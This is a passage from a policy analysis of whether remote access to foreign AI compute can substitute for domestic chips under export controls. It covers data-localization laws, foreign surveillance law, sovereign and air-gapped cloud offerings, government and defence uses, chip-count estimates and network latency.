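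Z.AI has tried to compensate for its limited compute with a new model design. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three or four times as large. If so, better algorithms can replace some of the missing compute, as Pilz and colleagues would predict. But developers with plenty of chips can usually adopt such improvements too, so they may not narrow the gap for long.

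The American government restricted rentals of chips because they worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and to treat remote access more like physical shipments. In the rule itself, BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It would have had little reason to extend those controls if rented chips were a poor substitute for owned ones.

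Defending chip restrictions by pointing to remote access is awkward, because the remote service has to be nearly as good as the chips or the excluded state loses something important. But a service that good also gives the excluded state most of what the restriction was supposed to withhold, so the restricting government will want to cut off access. The service can replace the chips without defeating the restriction only if it is good for ordinary purposes and useless for dangerous ones.

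Chatbot use on a phone is mostly harmless, which may be why it has spread widely with little interference. Rented compute is harder to separate from military use because the same chips can train a model, run a hospital's software or support a military project, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by limiting the quantity. An excluded state can therefore expect its remote access to be most secure for small everyday uses and least secure for the large-scale work that would come closest to replacing its own data centre.

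## Data-localization laws and the reach of foreign law

Foreign suppliers have little reason to restrict small, everyday uses of AI, such as a hospital summarising patients' records, but the hospital's own country may restrict them. Many states require certain data to stay inside their borders, and a few also require whoever handles the data to be beyond the reach of foreign governments. These rules may bar the hospital from using a good foreign AI service.

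### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital in Lyon wants a summary of a patient's file from a model that an American company runs in Virginia. The hospital's software encrypts the request, so the network companies that carry it across the Atlantic cannot read it. French and EU law apply from the start, because the hospital decides how to use the data and remains responsible for it.

The provider's computers in Virginia decrypt the request, and the model processes the file unencrypted in the chips' memory. EU data protection law still protects the patient, but American law now applies too, because the company is American and its machines are in the United States. The answer travels back encrypted, and the hospital stores it under French health rules.

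Providers also commonly log requests and answers for some weeks to detect abuse, unless the customer has negotiated other terms, and a court in the provider's country can order them to keep the logs longer. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of many customers who were not involved in the case. The duty to keep new logs ended that autumn, but the order could have changed the retention terms of a foreign customer such as a hospital.

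If the provider handles the request in a Paris data centre instead, the sending, processing and logging can all take place in France, but American law still applies to the company.

### Four kinds of rule

Localization laws differ in what they demand, and only some of them block a foreign AI service.

| Rule | Example | Can a provider process the data abroad? | Can an American company's in-country region process it? |
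|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a local copy | India: company accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer only on conditions | EU: personal data | Yes, if the conditions hold | Yes |
| Process inside the country | Australia: the national health record | No | Yes |
| Use a provider free of foreign legal reach | France: sensitive state data | No | No, unless an independent local company runs it |

India's Companies (Accounts) Rules require companies that keep their books electronically to back them up daily on servers in India. The requirement applies in every sector but only to accounting records, and a company that complies can still send its accounts to an AI model hosted abroad.

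The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in every sector. Data can leave the EU freely if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately. Otherwise the exporter needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses, and the people concerned must have enforceable rights. The Commission's current decision on the United States, adopted in 2023, covers American companies that certify themselves, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

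The GDPR therefore allows the Lyon hospital to use a certified American provider, but that permission is not very secure. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier decisions on the United States, in 2015 and 2020. According to Richard (2025), in the French Senate report *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, the court found in the second case that American intelligence agencies collected data disproportionately and that Europeans had too little legal redress. A challenge to the current decision failed in September 2025.

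Section 77 of Australia's My Health Records Act 2012 forbids the operators of the national health record system, and their registered contractors, from holding records or processing the information in them outside Australia. The ban does not cover information that identifies no one, or a hospital's own notes.

In France, Article 31 of the 2024 SREN digital law requires state administrations and some public bodies to keep particularly sensitive data with providers that protect it from access by non-EU authorities. In practice, the provider must hold SecNumCloud, a security qualification from the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. A prime minister's circular of February 2026 repeated the requirement and applied it to health data, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Later that month, the decree needed to give Article 31 full effect had still not been issued, according to the National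 Assembly report *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Latombe, 2026).

Some rules fall between these types. A French decree of March 2026 requires companies that host health data to store it in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and to tell customers how they deal with the risk of access by non-EU states, according to AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a note from the Paris public hospitals' legal department. A storage rule does not necessarily forbid processing abroad, so it may allow an AI provider to process data there if the provider deletes each request immediately, but not if it keeps logs for a month.

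In *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* (2023), the OECD counted 100 localization measures in 40 countries at the start of 2023. More than two-thirds were strict, requiring local storage and also prohibiting the data from leaving the country. The count is nearly four years old.

### Local data without local chips

Under a local-processing rule, only chips inside the country can lawfully run a model on the protected data, however good or cheap remote access is. If other states stop the country from buying chips, it may have no lawful AI service for that data.

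How much this matters depends on how much data is protected and how strict the chip limit is. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time performs about 200 billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Summarizing a 10,000-token file in 1,000 tokens takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly 22 seconds on one H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed. The 1,700 H100s in the AI Diffusion rule's yearly licence-free allowance could produce more than six million such summaries a day.

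A country of 50 million people has roughly a million doctor's appointments a day, so even this small allowance would be enough to summarize each one several times. A country under a moderate cap on chips can therefore still require health data to be processed locally, if use stays this light. But an AI agent that works through a case in many steps may use a hundred times as many tokens, and the same chips could handle only about 67,000 such cases a day. Under a complete ban, the country would have to rely on old chips or whatever its own industry could make.

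Hospitals would also need a model to run on the chips. They could run an open-weight model themselves, but they could use the best closed models only if a foreign company agreed to install them in a data centre inside the country.

A rule against foreign-controlled providers makes the shortage worse. The American rule of November 2026 makes it easier for American cloud companies than for local ones to bring advanced chips into countries such as Indonesia. If Indonesia adopted a French-style rule for its health data, it would exclude the companies best placed to bring in chips.

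The EU avoids part of this difficulty because its rules generally require data to stay in the EU, not in a particular member state. The Diffusion rule would have capped AI chip exports to Poland but not to Germany, and a Polish hospital could still have used a German data centre. An excluded state without such neighbours would have to rely on its own chips.

### Why location does not settle jurisdiction

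Chips located in a country remain exposed to foreign law if a foreign company operates them, because states claim authority over their companies as well as their territory.

The best-known American example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets the US government require a provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether or not the data is in the United States. The act can therefore cover data in a Paris data centre that belongs to an American company's subsidiary, if the company controls that data. Richard explains that a judge must first issue a warrant, which requires reasonable grounds to think that the data contains evidence of a crime within American jurisdiction.

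Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has a lower threshold than the CLOUD Act. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American providers without individual warrants, and Latombe notes that this includes data in the cloud. A ministry or a strategic company has more reason to worry about section 702 than about the CLOUD Act, which mainly affects people under criminal investigation.

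Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A provider that receives an American order not based on such an agreement may have to break either American or European law.

Other suppliers' governments have similar powers. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and French parliamentary investigators concluded that this could expose foreigners' data held by Chinese companies. An excluded state that replaces an American provider with a Chinese one therefore becomes subject to the Chinese government's reach instead of the American government's. In 2023, India adopted a data law with effects abroad, and the EU passed a regulation on electronic evidence that lets a member state's authorities order a cloud provider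 to produce data wherever the data is stored.

### Microsoft's evidence in Paris

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives, including the legal affairs director, Anton Carniaux (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025). Senators asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French consent. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he replied, according to the inquiry's English summary, *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*. The question was about data that Microsoft received through UGAP, a central purchasing body for the public sector, heise online's *Not sovereign* reported.

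Carniaux's answer was about what American law could compel and is not evidence that Microsoft had handed over any French data. In May 2026 the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, told a National Assembly inquiry under oath that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, and that it had promised by contract to challenge all such demands in court. The hearing's record, the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), includes a similar statement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that no request had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

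These statements suggest that disclosures are rare, but outsiders cannot fully check them. Google's representative told the same hearing that American law prevented the company from giving details of FISA requests, and that its public reports give only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. The risk is probably very small for a French hospital, but an excluded state's government has more reason to worry because American intelligence agencies are likely to take more interest in its data.

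### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would make the reach of foreign law a standard consideration in public purchasing. According to the proposal, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies hold more than 70%.

The proposal would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, sets out the main requirements:

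- **Level 1:** The provider keeps its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited software flaws to foreign authorities.
- **Level 2:** The staff who run the service must be in the EU too. A foreign-controlled provider must take measures to block foreign access to data, keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
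- **Level 3:** The provider must be under EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised its home country as meeting certain conditions.
- **Level 4:** No foreign country qualifies for an exception, and the provider must have effective control over all the software.

Nearly every provider selling cloud services to public bodies would have to meet level 1. Member states would assess which public activities need a higher level, in sectors such as healthcare, energy and transport. Some private companies could make similar assessments, and the Commission could later require them to. The Commission expects only a relatively small proportion of public-sector work to need the strictest treatment, according to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*.

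If an AI model sold through an API counts as a cloud service, a public hospital in Lyon could no longer use an American company's model that runs in Virginia. It could still use the company's Paris data centre at level 1 and perhaps level 2. Level 3 would be much harder for American companies, because one condition for recognition is that a provider's home country cannot compel it to degrade or disrupt its services, and American sanctions and export controls make that difficult to show.

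Even European AI companies might find Level 4 difficult to meet. Most use Nvidia chips, which depend on Nvidia's own software, and a strict reading of the software requirement could rule out that software.

None of this is in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described the act as a proposal in August. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it, and it would not apply until a year after entering into force. Covington expects the sovereignty levels to be among the main points of political dispute.

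### What the sovereignty products provide

American companies have responded to these concerns by selling "sovereign" versions of their products. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford brief. They found that the products give customers more control over where data goes and who runs the machines, but often change how customers depend on the seller without ending that dependence.

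Nvidia goes furthest towards local ownership. It sells complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, often to national telecoms companies that run them. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries by June 2026. Nvidia says they keep data in the country and out of reach of foreign authorities. That claim is plausible for data that a local company controls, but the buyer must first obtain the chips, so the product is least available to the states that American export controls target. Those controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

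Microsoft, Google and AWS sell three broad types of service. In the simplest, the American company runs the data centre and adds technical controls that keep data in the region. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the technical controls do not remove American jurisdiction.

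In the second type, a local company operates the American technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software and obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. Google's representative told the National Assembly that Google has a non-voting observer's seat. Bleu, the comparable service built on Microsoft's technology, belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud also has European staff and separate infrastructure, but AWS owns it outright, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection weaker. The third type is a disconnected system, sometimes fully air-gapped, used mostly for defence and critical infrastructure.

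Local operators such as S3NS offer the best combination of capable technology and legal protection, but they do not remove dependence on foreign suppliers. The Senate inquiry argued that the American supplier could still cut off access to the technology. Setting up S3NS took five years, even though France had unrestricted access to chips throughout.

OpenAI sells local access to its models but not ownership of them. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme, about half of them connected to its Stargate data-centre projects. Partner countries can adapt the models to local languages and, in some cases, have them run on local chips, but they cannot inspect the models or retrain them independently. The company has also shelved its Stargate project in Britain, so even a close American ally could not count on the planned data centre.

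### Encryption

Encryption could in principle put data beyond the reach of foreign law, since a provider cannot decrypt data without the keys. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time. This protects stored files well. If the Lyon hospital did this and an American court demanded its archive, Microsoft could supply only unreadable data.

Inference is different because an ordinary model can only summarise unencrypted text. The hospital has to let the provider's machines decrypt the file, and whoever controls those machines may be able to copy it while it is decrypted. Revoking the key afterwards does not retrieve a copy or delete a log. According to Richard, ANSSI considers encryption insufficient protection against the reach of foreign law, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud as well.

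Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but so far they have been far too slow for large models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts its working memory and isolates the program from whoever runs the data centre. The chip also issues a signed statement of which software it is running. The customer's system, such as a hospital's, checks this statement and releases the key to its data only if the software is the version it expects.

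This greatly reduces what a provider can see, and therefore what a court can make it disclose. AWS made this argument to the National Assembly, saying that the law can demand only data a company is technically able to access. But confidential computing still leaves several things exposed:

- The provider can see which hospital sent a request, when, and roughly how long it was.
- The approved software may itself keep logs or send text elsewhere, and a customer often cannot inspect the software around a closed model.
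- The hospital has to trust the chip maker, usually an American company, to sign honest statements.
- Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break the protection, as security researchers have done with several such systems.

A provider under a secret order might also change the software. A customer could detect the change from the signed statement, but only by examining every update carefully. Few hospitals could do this, though a large ministry might.

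Confidential computing also does not satisfy a strict local-processing rule. A chip in Virginia that decrypts an Australian health record is still processing it outside Australia, however well it hides the contents. The technology could give legislators a reason to relax such rules, but a hospital cannot use it to avoid them.

### Whether states could simply repeal these laws

A supporter of chip restrictions can reply that states impose localization on themselves, so a government whose law leaves its hospitals without AI can change that law.

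This is a good reply when the law is mainly protectionist. One sign of protectionism is that a rule covers data regardless of its sensitivity. A French bill of 2025 originally required protection from foreign law for all public data in the cloud. The Senate's law committee limited it to sensitive data because ANSSI had advised that foreign powers are not equally interested in all public data. The committee also feared that a broader rule would breach EU and world trade rules against discrimination. Another sign is a preference unrelated to risk. The proposed EU act would have public buyers favour suppliers that contribute to European industry, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120, but this preference does little to protect patients' privacy.

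Repeal is a weaker answer to data restrictions when they protect rights or security. The GDPR's limits on transfers rest on rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lawmakers cannot override with an ordinary statute. Security rules address powers that foreign governments actually have. A state that repeals such a rule gains an AI service but gives up some privacy or security, and that loss should count against remote access.

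The United States applies the same reasoning to its own data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has prohibited or restricted deals that would give companies from China, Russia and several other countries access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data, including health records of more than 10,000 people. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or anonymised, but it allows some deals that meet security requirements. The US government would be inconsistent if it treated Chinese access to American health records as a security threat but China's concern about American access as a problem of China's own making.

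The same localization law also does far more harm in a country without chips. France's national audit office found that SecNumCloud services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary services. French hospitals still get the service despite the surcharge. A state with an identical law but no access to chips might get no service for its protected data, and the chip restriction would cause most of that extra harm.

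Governments can also grant temporary exemptions, though these may be difficult to end. France put its Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical research data set up in 2019, on Microsoft's cloud. Documents given to the Senate inquiry suggested that a French alternative would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to provide the service for two years, but the platform was still on its cloud six years later. By April 2026 the Hub had chosen the French provider Scaleway, according to testimony in the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026). An excluded state that made the same exception might have no domestic provider to move to.

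### How much economic use the rules cover

The OECD's count gives a rule about company accounts the same weight as one about all personal data, so it is a poor measure of the share of economic activity affected. The combined size of the sectors that strict rules usually target gives a rough upper limit on that share. In the EU, these sectors produce about a quarter of economic output. Public administration, education, health and social care account for just under a fifth, and finance for about a twentieth.

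Much of the work in these sectors involves no protected data. A teacher who drafts a lesson plan or a hospital engineer who looks up a repair manual can use a foreign model freely. If a fifth to a half of AI use in these sectors involved protected data, strict sectoral rules would cover roughly 5% to 12% of ordinary economic use. The fifth and the half are guesses. The share covered would be much higher in a country that required local processing of all personal data, because so many business documents contain someone's name.

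In most countries, localization law probably leaves most ordinary AI use open to foreign providers. But the uses it closes to them are concentrated in hospitals, public offices and banks, and the White House listed healthcare, government and banking among the uses its chip restrictions would not affect.

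## Government and defence uses

Data-localization laws limit where a public office may send its data. Some offices also face limits that changing the law would not remove. Their work suffers if an outsider learns what they are asking, if the service stops during a war, or if the provider disapproves of the purpose. Other offices do work much like a private company's, so the value of remote access depends a great deal on which part of the state is using it.

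### What each public task requires

| Use | Foreign API | In-country region | Air-gapped system | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine administration | Yes, for unprotected text | Yes | More than the task needs | A leak or a day's outage does little harm |
| Tax and health records | Rarely | Yes, with a trusted operator | Yes, at extra cost | One leak can expose a whole population |
| Policing | No, for case files | For some tasks | Yes | Files name informants, and providers forbid some police uses |
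| Protection of critical infrastructure | For general advice | Yes, with a backup on site | Yes | The system must work when networks fail |
| Intelligence analysis | No | No | Yes | The questions themselves are secret |
| Military operations | No | No | At headquarters only | An enemy will attack the connection |

A ministry can use a foreign API to draft letters or summarise replies to a public consultation about as safely as a company can, but some governments want more control. On 21 May 2026, Germany's digital ministry awarded contracts worth €250 million for a federal AI cloud to two consortia, neither of which included a large American cloud company, according to *Germany's Stack Goes Live* (Massow, 2026).

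Tax and health records usually need to be kept in an in-country cloud region, even where the law would allow a transfer abroad. They cover everyone, including ministers and intelligence officers, and a leaked medical history, unlike a stolen card number, cannot be replaced. But most of this work can be delayed during a short outage, so a state that trusts the operator does not need full isolation. Police files are more sensitive, and running an open-weight model on isolated machines would protect informants and avoid the providers' rules.

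An electricity company can safely ask a foreign model for general maintenance advice. A model that monitors the grid for faults must keep running when the internet fails, so at least part of it should run on the company's own site. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires customers who let Anthropic's models control dangerous equipment to make sure that the equipment stops or stays in a safe state if the connection is lost.

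Remote access is technically good enough for intelligence analysis, and Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges cloud compute more than sufficient. An analyst summarising intercepted messages can wait a second for an answer. The objection to using remote access for this work is secrecy. Tan makes an exception for autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which still need physical chips. A drone that loses its radio link can use only its onboard computer, so even an air-gapped data centre at headquarters cannot help it.

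### Secrecy and section 702

A government's requests to a model can reveal as much as its documents. If a defence ministry asks a model to compare routes for moving air-defence batteries to a certain border, anyone who reads the request learns which weapons the ministry has and where it fears an attack. The provider's machines must decrypt the request to answer it, and the provider's government may then be able to obtain it.

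For American providers, the main legal route has been section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government could direct American communications providers to help it collect foreign intelligence from non-Americans whom it reasonably believed to be abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first wrote procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collected. A special court reviewed the procedures and could approve them for up to a year.

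A foreign official who uses an American API fits that description well. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year in this way, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results (Michigan Public, 2026).

Congress failed to renew Section 702, and an automatic repeal took effect on 12 June 2026, but companies must still obey existing orders until they expire. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that in November some members of both intelligence committees were pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets, possibly through the annual defence bill.

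If section 702 ends, private foreigners will gain more protection than foreign governments. The agencies would generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. That test would protect a private person such as a doctor in Lyon, but it would hardly protect a foreign defence ministry, which is part of a foreign power by definition. The warrant requirement that critics in Congress most want would not protect the ministry either, because it concerns searches for Americans' information.

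Surveillance can also be a reason for a supplier's government to leave remote access open. One argument Tan lists against restricting Chinese companies' use of American clouds is that their activity there might show American agencies how Chinese AI is progressing. Tan leaves open how much that intelligence is worth. Chinese companies seem to take the risk of surveillance seriously, and Tan thinks they have probably preferred data centres in third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

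Confidential computing would reduce the exposure, but only for a ministry willing to trust an American chip maker with its secrets.

### Availability in wartime

An army that uses foreign cloud services has to plan for losing access to them. An enemy can cut undersea cables, jam satellite signals and attack networks, and is most likely to do so when the army most needs its systems. The supplier's government can also stop the service if it opposes the war or wants to influence how it ends.

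Government data can be safer on foreign machines, however. A week before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let government data move to clouds abroad, and an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. A copy abroad may be the best protection for land registers or tax records. Ukraine could rely on foreign clouds because their owners and the owners' governments supported it. An excluded state is much less likely to have that support in a war, especially against an ally of its supplier.

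### Providers' rules on use

A provider may also object to what a government does with its service. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and said its standard terms prohibited such use.

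On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, that it sold to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had not opened any of the ministry's content. They had used Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

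Microsoft presented this as its own decision, made under standard terms that bind all its customers, including defence ministries. The withdrawal was narrow. Microsoft still provides the ministry with services including software, cloud services and AI translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company published the summary on 4 June 2026 and is changing how it reviews national-security work before signing contracts.

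Israel had an alternative to Microsoft's cloud. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. An excluded state would probably have fewer alternatives. Many people will think Microsoft was right to act, but a defence ministry still has to plan for a supplier that may withdraw service because it objects to the ministry's operations.

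AI developers are selective about which foreign security customers they accept. OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its key allies under its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. It also considers democratic governance, human rights and oversight, so an alliance alone does not qualify a government. The company does not rule out offensive operations or all targeting work, but it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without appropriate human judgement. It may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if the partner persistently departs from these principles.

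Anthropic's general policy is stricter. It forbids using the models for weapons design, targeting software, battlefield management or predictive policing, or to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. Anthropic may agree to different terms with certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. According to *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic had already made exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies. A foreign ministry can ask for such an exception but has no right to one.

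Enforcing these rules also makes secrecy harder, because the provider has to know something about how customers use its model. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend accounts. Under OpenAI's contract with the US defence department, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and the company's safety researchers stay involved. A foreign defence ministry would find it much harder to let American staff into a secret system.

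### How an air-gapped cloud works

Governments that want a foreign company's technology without its supervision can buy an air-gapped cloud. The software that starts machines, checks passwords and assigns chips runs on the provider's systems in an ordinary cloud, but in Google's air-gapped product it runs on racks at the customer's site. Google built the product to run permanently without a connection to the company or the internet, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*.

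BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr), has ordered Google's air-gapped Distributed Cloud for the Bundeswehr's own data centres. It aims to have two physically separate clouds working by the end of 2027, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*. Google Cloud (2025) announced that NATO's communications agency had chosen the same product for a training and analysis centre that handles classified work. Britain's defence ministry had signed a similar deal some months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

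Several foreign suppliers remain involved in such a system. Google Cloud says that Nvidia makes the chips for Google's best on-site models, and that customers can buy the machines from Google or other sellers. Google supplies the weights of its Gemini models, which became available in preview on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in April 2026, according to Nvidia. The weights are stored in the customer's building, but Nvidia's confidential computing guards them against unauthorised access, so the customer cannot freely copy or inspect them.

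Local staff can run an air-gapped foreign cloud. T-Systems, a German company, manages software updates for its air-gapped version of Google Cloud with staff in Germany, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Ultra secure air gapped Google Cloud hosted by T-Systems*. According to heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*, the head of BWI says that the Bundeswehr's data centres have no direct connection to Google's systems and that updates are carefully checked before installation.

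Google states in *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a lobbying paper on the German parliament's register, that the Bundeswehr's system can in principle manage without updates from Google. But under Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy*, operators must normally install each new feature version within 60 days, or 120 at the latest, and may not skip any. A customer that missed a year of updates would still have a working system, but it would have known security flaws, ageing models and many versions to install before it caught up. Isolation makes the flaws harder to exploit, though an insider or an infected storage device could still do damage.

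The next problem would be hardware, because chips fail and the ministry could replace them only from its own stock. A closed model could stop working much sooner if its licence or security certificate expired, so a careful buyer would specify in the contract who can renew it. The Bundeswehr could probably keep its cloud running through a political dispute of some months, but after a permanent break the cloud would gradually decline.

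German critics doubt that this is enough. According to heise online, the conservative MP Roderich Kiesewetter compared the risk to that of American F-35 fighter jets, which need maintenance and updates from the US. Meinhardt and colleagues also question how isolated some of these systems are, and note that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a remote shutdown.

### How many chips a ministry needs

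Air-gapped systems require chips inside the country, so their value to an excluded state depends on how many chips it needs. A ministry might have 50,000 officials who each send 40 requests in an eight-hour day. If the average request contains 3,000 tokens (about four or five pages of English) and the average answer 500, the ministry's model reads 6 billion tokens and writes 1 billion every working day. If peak load is three times the average, the model must read about 625,000 tokens a second and write about 104,000.

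The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its service's actual speeds in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). It ran a model with 671 billion parameters on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. A server with eight H800s wrote 14,800 tokens a second, or read 73,700. It had already processed more than half of the text it read, so it read about 32,000 new tokens a second.

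At these speeds, the ministry needs 20 servers for reading and 8 for writing, with 224 chips in total. The AI Diffusion rule would have exempted about 1,700 GPUs a year, more than seven times that number. Ten such ministries would need 2,240 chips, less than 5% of the rule's three-year national cap.

The real number would probably be higher. DeepSeek reached its speeds by spreading the model over many servers, 18 at a time for generating text, and a small cluster cannot do this as efficiently. At half the speed, the ministry would need 448 chips. It would also need spare capacity on each isolated network, since a secret system cannot use idle chips on an ordinary one. Even a very small office needs two servers, because the model's weights take up about 671 gigabytes and the eight H100s in one server hold only 640.

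AI agents would change the result much more. If officials handed whole cases to agents that used ten times as many tokens, the ministry would need about 2,240 chips and would exceed the exemption. With a hundred times as many tokens, it would need 22,400 chips, almost half the national cap. Today's office use therefore fits easily within a moderate limit on chips, but heavy use of agents may not. Under a complete ban, a ministry could not lawfully import even the two servers that a small office needs.

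### Whether chip restrictions were meant to spare these uses

Supporters of chip restrictions can answer that they promised to spare ordinary economic uses, not military ones such as planning air strikes, and that the policy is working as intended if an adversary's army cannot rely on remote AI. This is a fair answer for military operations and most intelligence work. An excluded state loses something it values in these areas, but that loss does not count against the argument that the restrictions are narrow.

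The answer does not apply to every part of government. The White House named foreign governments among those that would keep access to American technology, and many public systems serve both civilian and national security purposes.

A tax office that uses AI to find undeclared income may hold files that also show who works for the intelligence service and how much the arms factories produce. That gives the state a reason to isolate the system, even though tax collection is not a military activity. Germany's federal IT centre, a civilian body under the Finance Ministry, chose the same kind of isolation as the army. It ordered an air-gapped cloud worth about €410 million from the German company Ionos, with updates arriving on portable storage devices, according to Nordot. An excluded state that wanted the same isolation would need chips at home, even for peaceful uses.

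Health systems similarly have both civilian and military uses. Software that decides which emergency patient a hospital treats first would also sort wounded soldiers in a war. Anthropic allows such recommendations if a qualified person reviews them and the patient knows that AI was involved, so providers' rules are not the main obstacle. In peacetime, a cloud region inside the country would usually be enough, with a smaller open-weight model on the hospital's own machines as a backup. A government that restricts chips cannot block the military use without also blocking the civilian one, because both run on the same machines.

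Remote access is the weakest substitute for domestic compute in cyber defence. An electricity company searching its software for flaws does much the same work as an attacker preparing to break in. Providers therefore limit what their models will do for such work and give fuller access to customers they have checked. Anthropic has a verification programme for these customers. OpenAI has made similar arrangements with EU institutions and eight countries, including Japan, Poland and Australia, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes national security partnership principles for government AI use*.

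All of these are allies or close partners of the United States. An electricity company in an excluded state would probably struggle to get the same access, although its customers need power as much as anyone else's. If it did get access, its requests would reveal weaknesses in the national grid to a foreign company and possibly to that company's government. Running an open-weight model on the electricity company's own chips would keep this information private, but the model might miss flaws that the best closed models would find.

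## Response time and the reliability of the connection

Even if a government trusts a foreign provider with its data, distance makes every answer slightly slower, and a broken cable can cut off access altogether. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) reports network delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for popular AI services, depending on the provider and the user's location, and gives this as a reason to run models closer to users. That reason is weak for most office work, because the model takes far longer to write an answer than the network takes to deliver it.

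### Where the time goes

The time between sending a request and receiving the whole answer is roughly:

*T* = *kR* + *W* + *P* + *nt*

- *R* is the network round trip, the time a signal takes to reach the data centre and come back, and *k* is the number of round trips before the answer begins.
- *W* is the wait in a queue for free chips.
- *P* is the time the model takes to read the prompt.
- *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *t* is the time the model takes to write each one.

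The last three terms follow the formula in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025), which covers only what happens in the data centre. Engineers often combine *W* and *P* into the "time to first token", as *FairBatching* (2025) explains. When a customer measures this time from abroad, it also includes network delay.

The provider can send each token as soon as the model generates it, so distance delays the start of the answer but does not slow the words that follow. If the connection is already open, *k* is 1. Opening a new encrypted connection usually adds two round trips.

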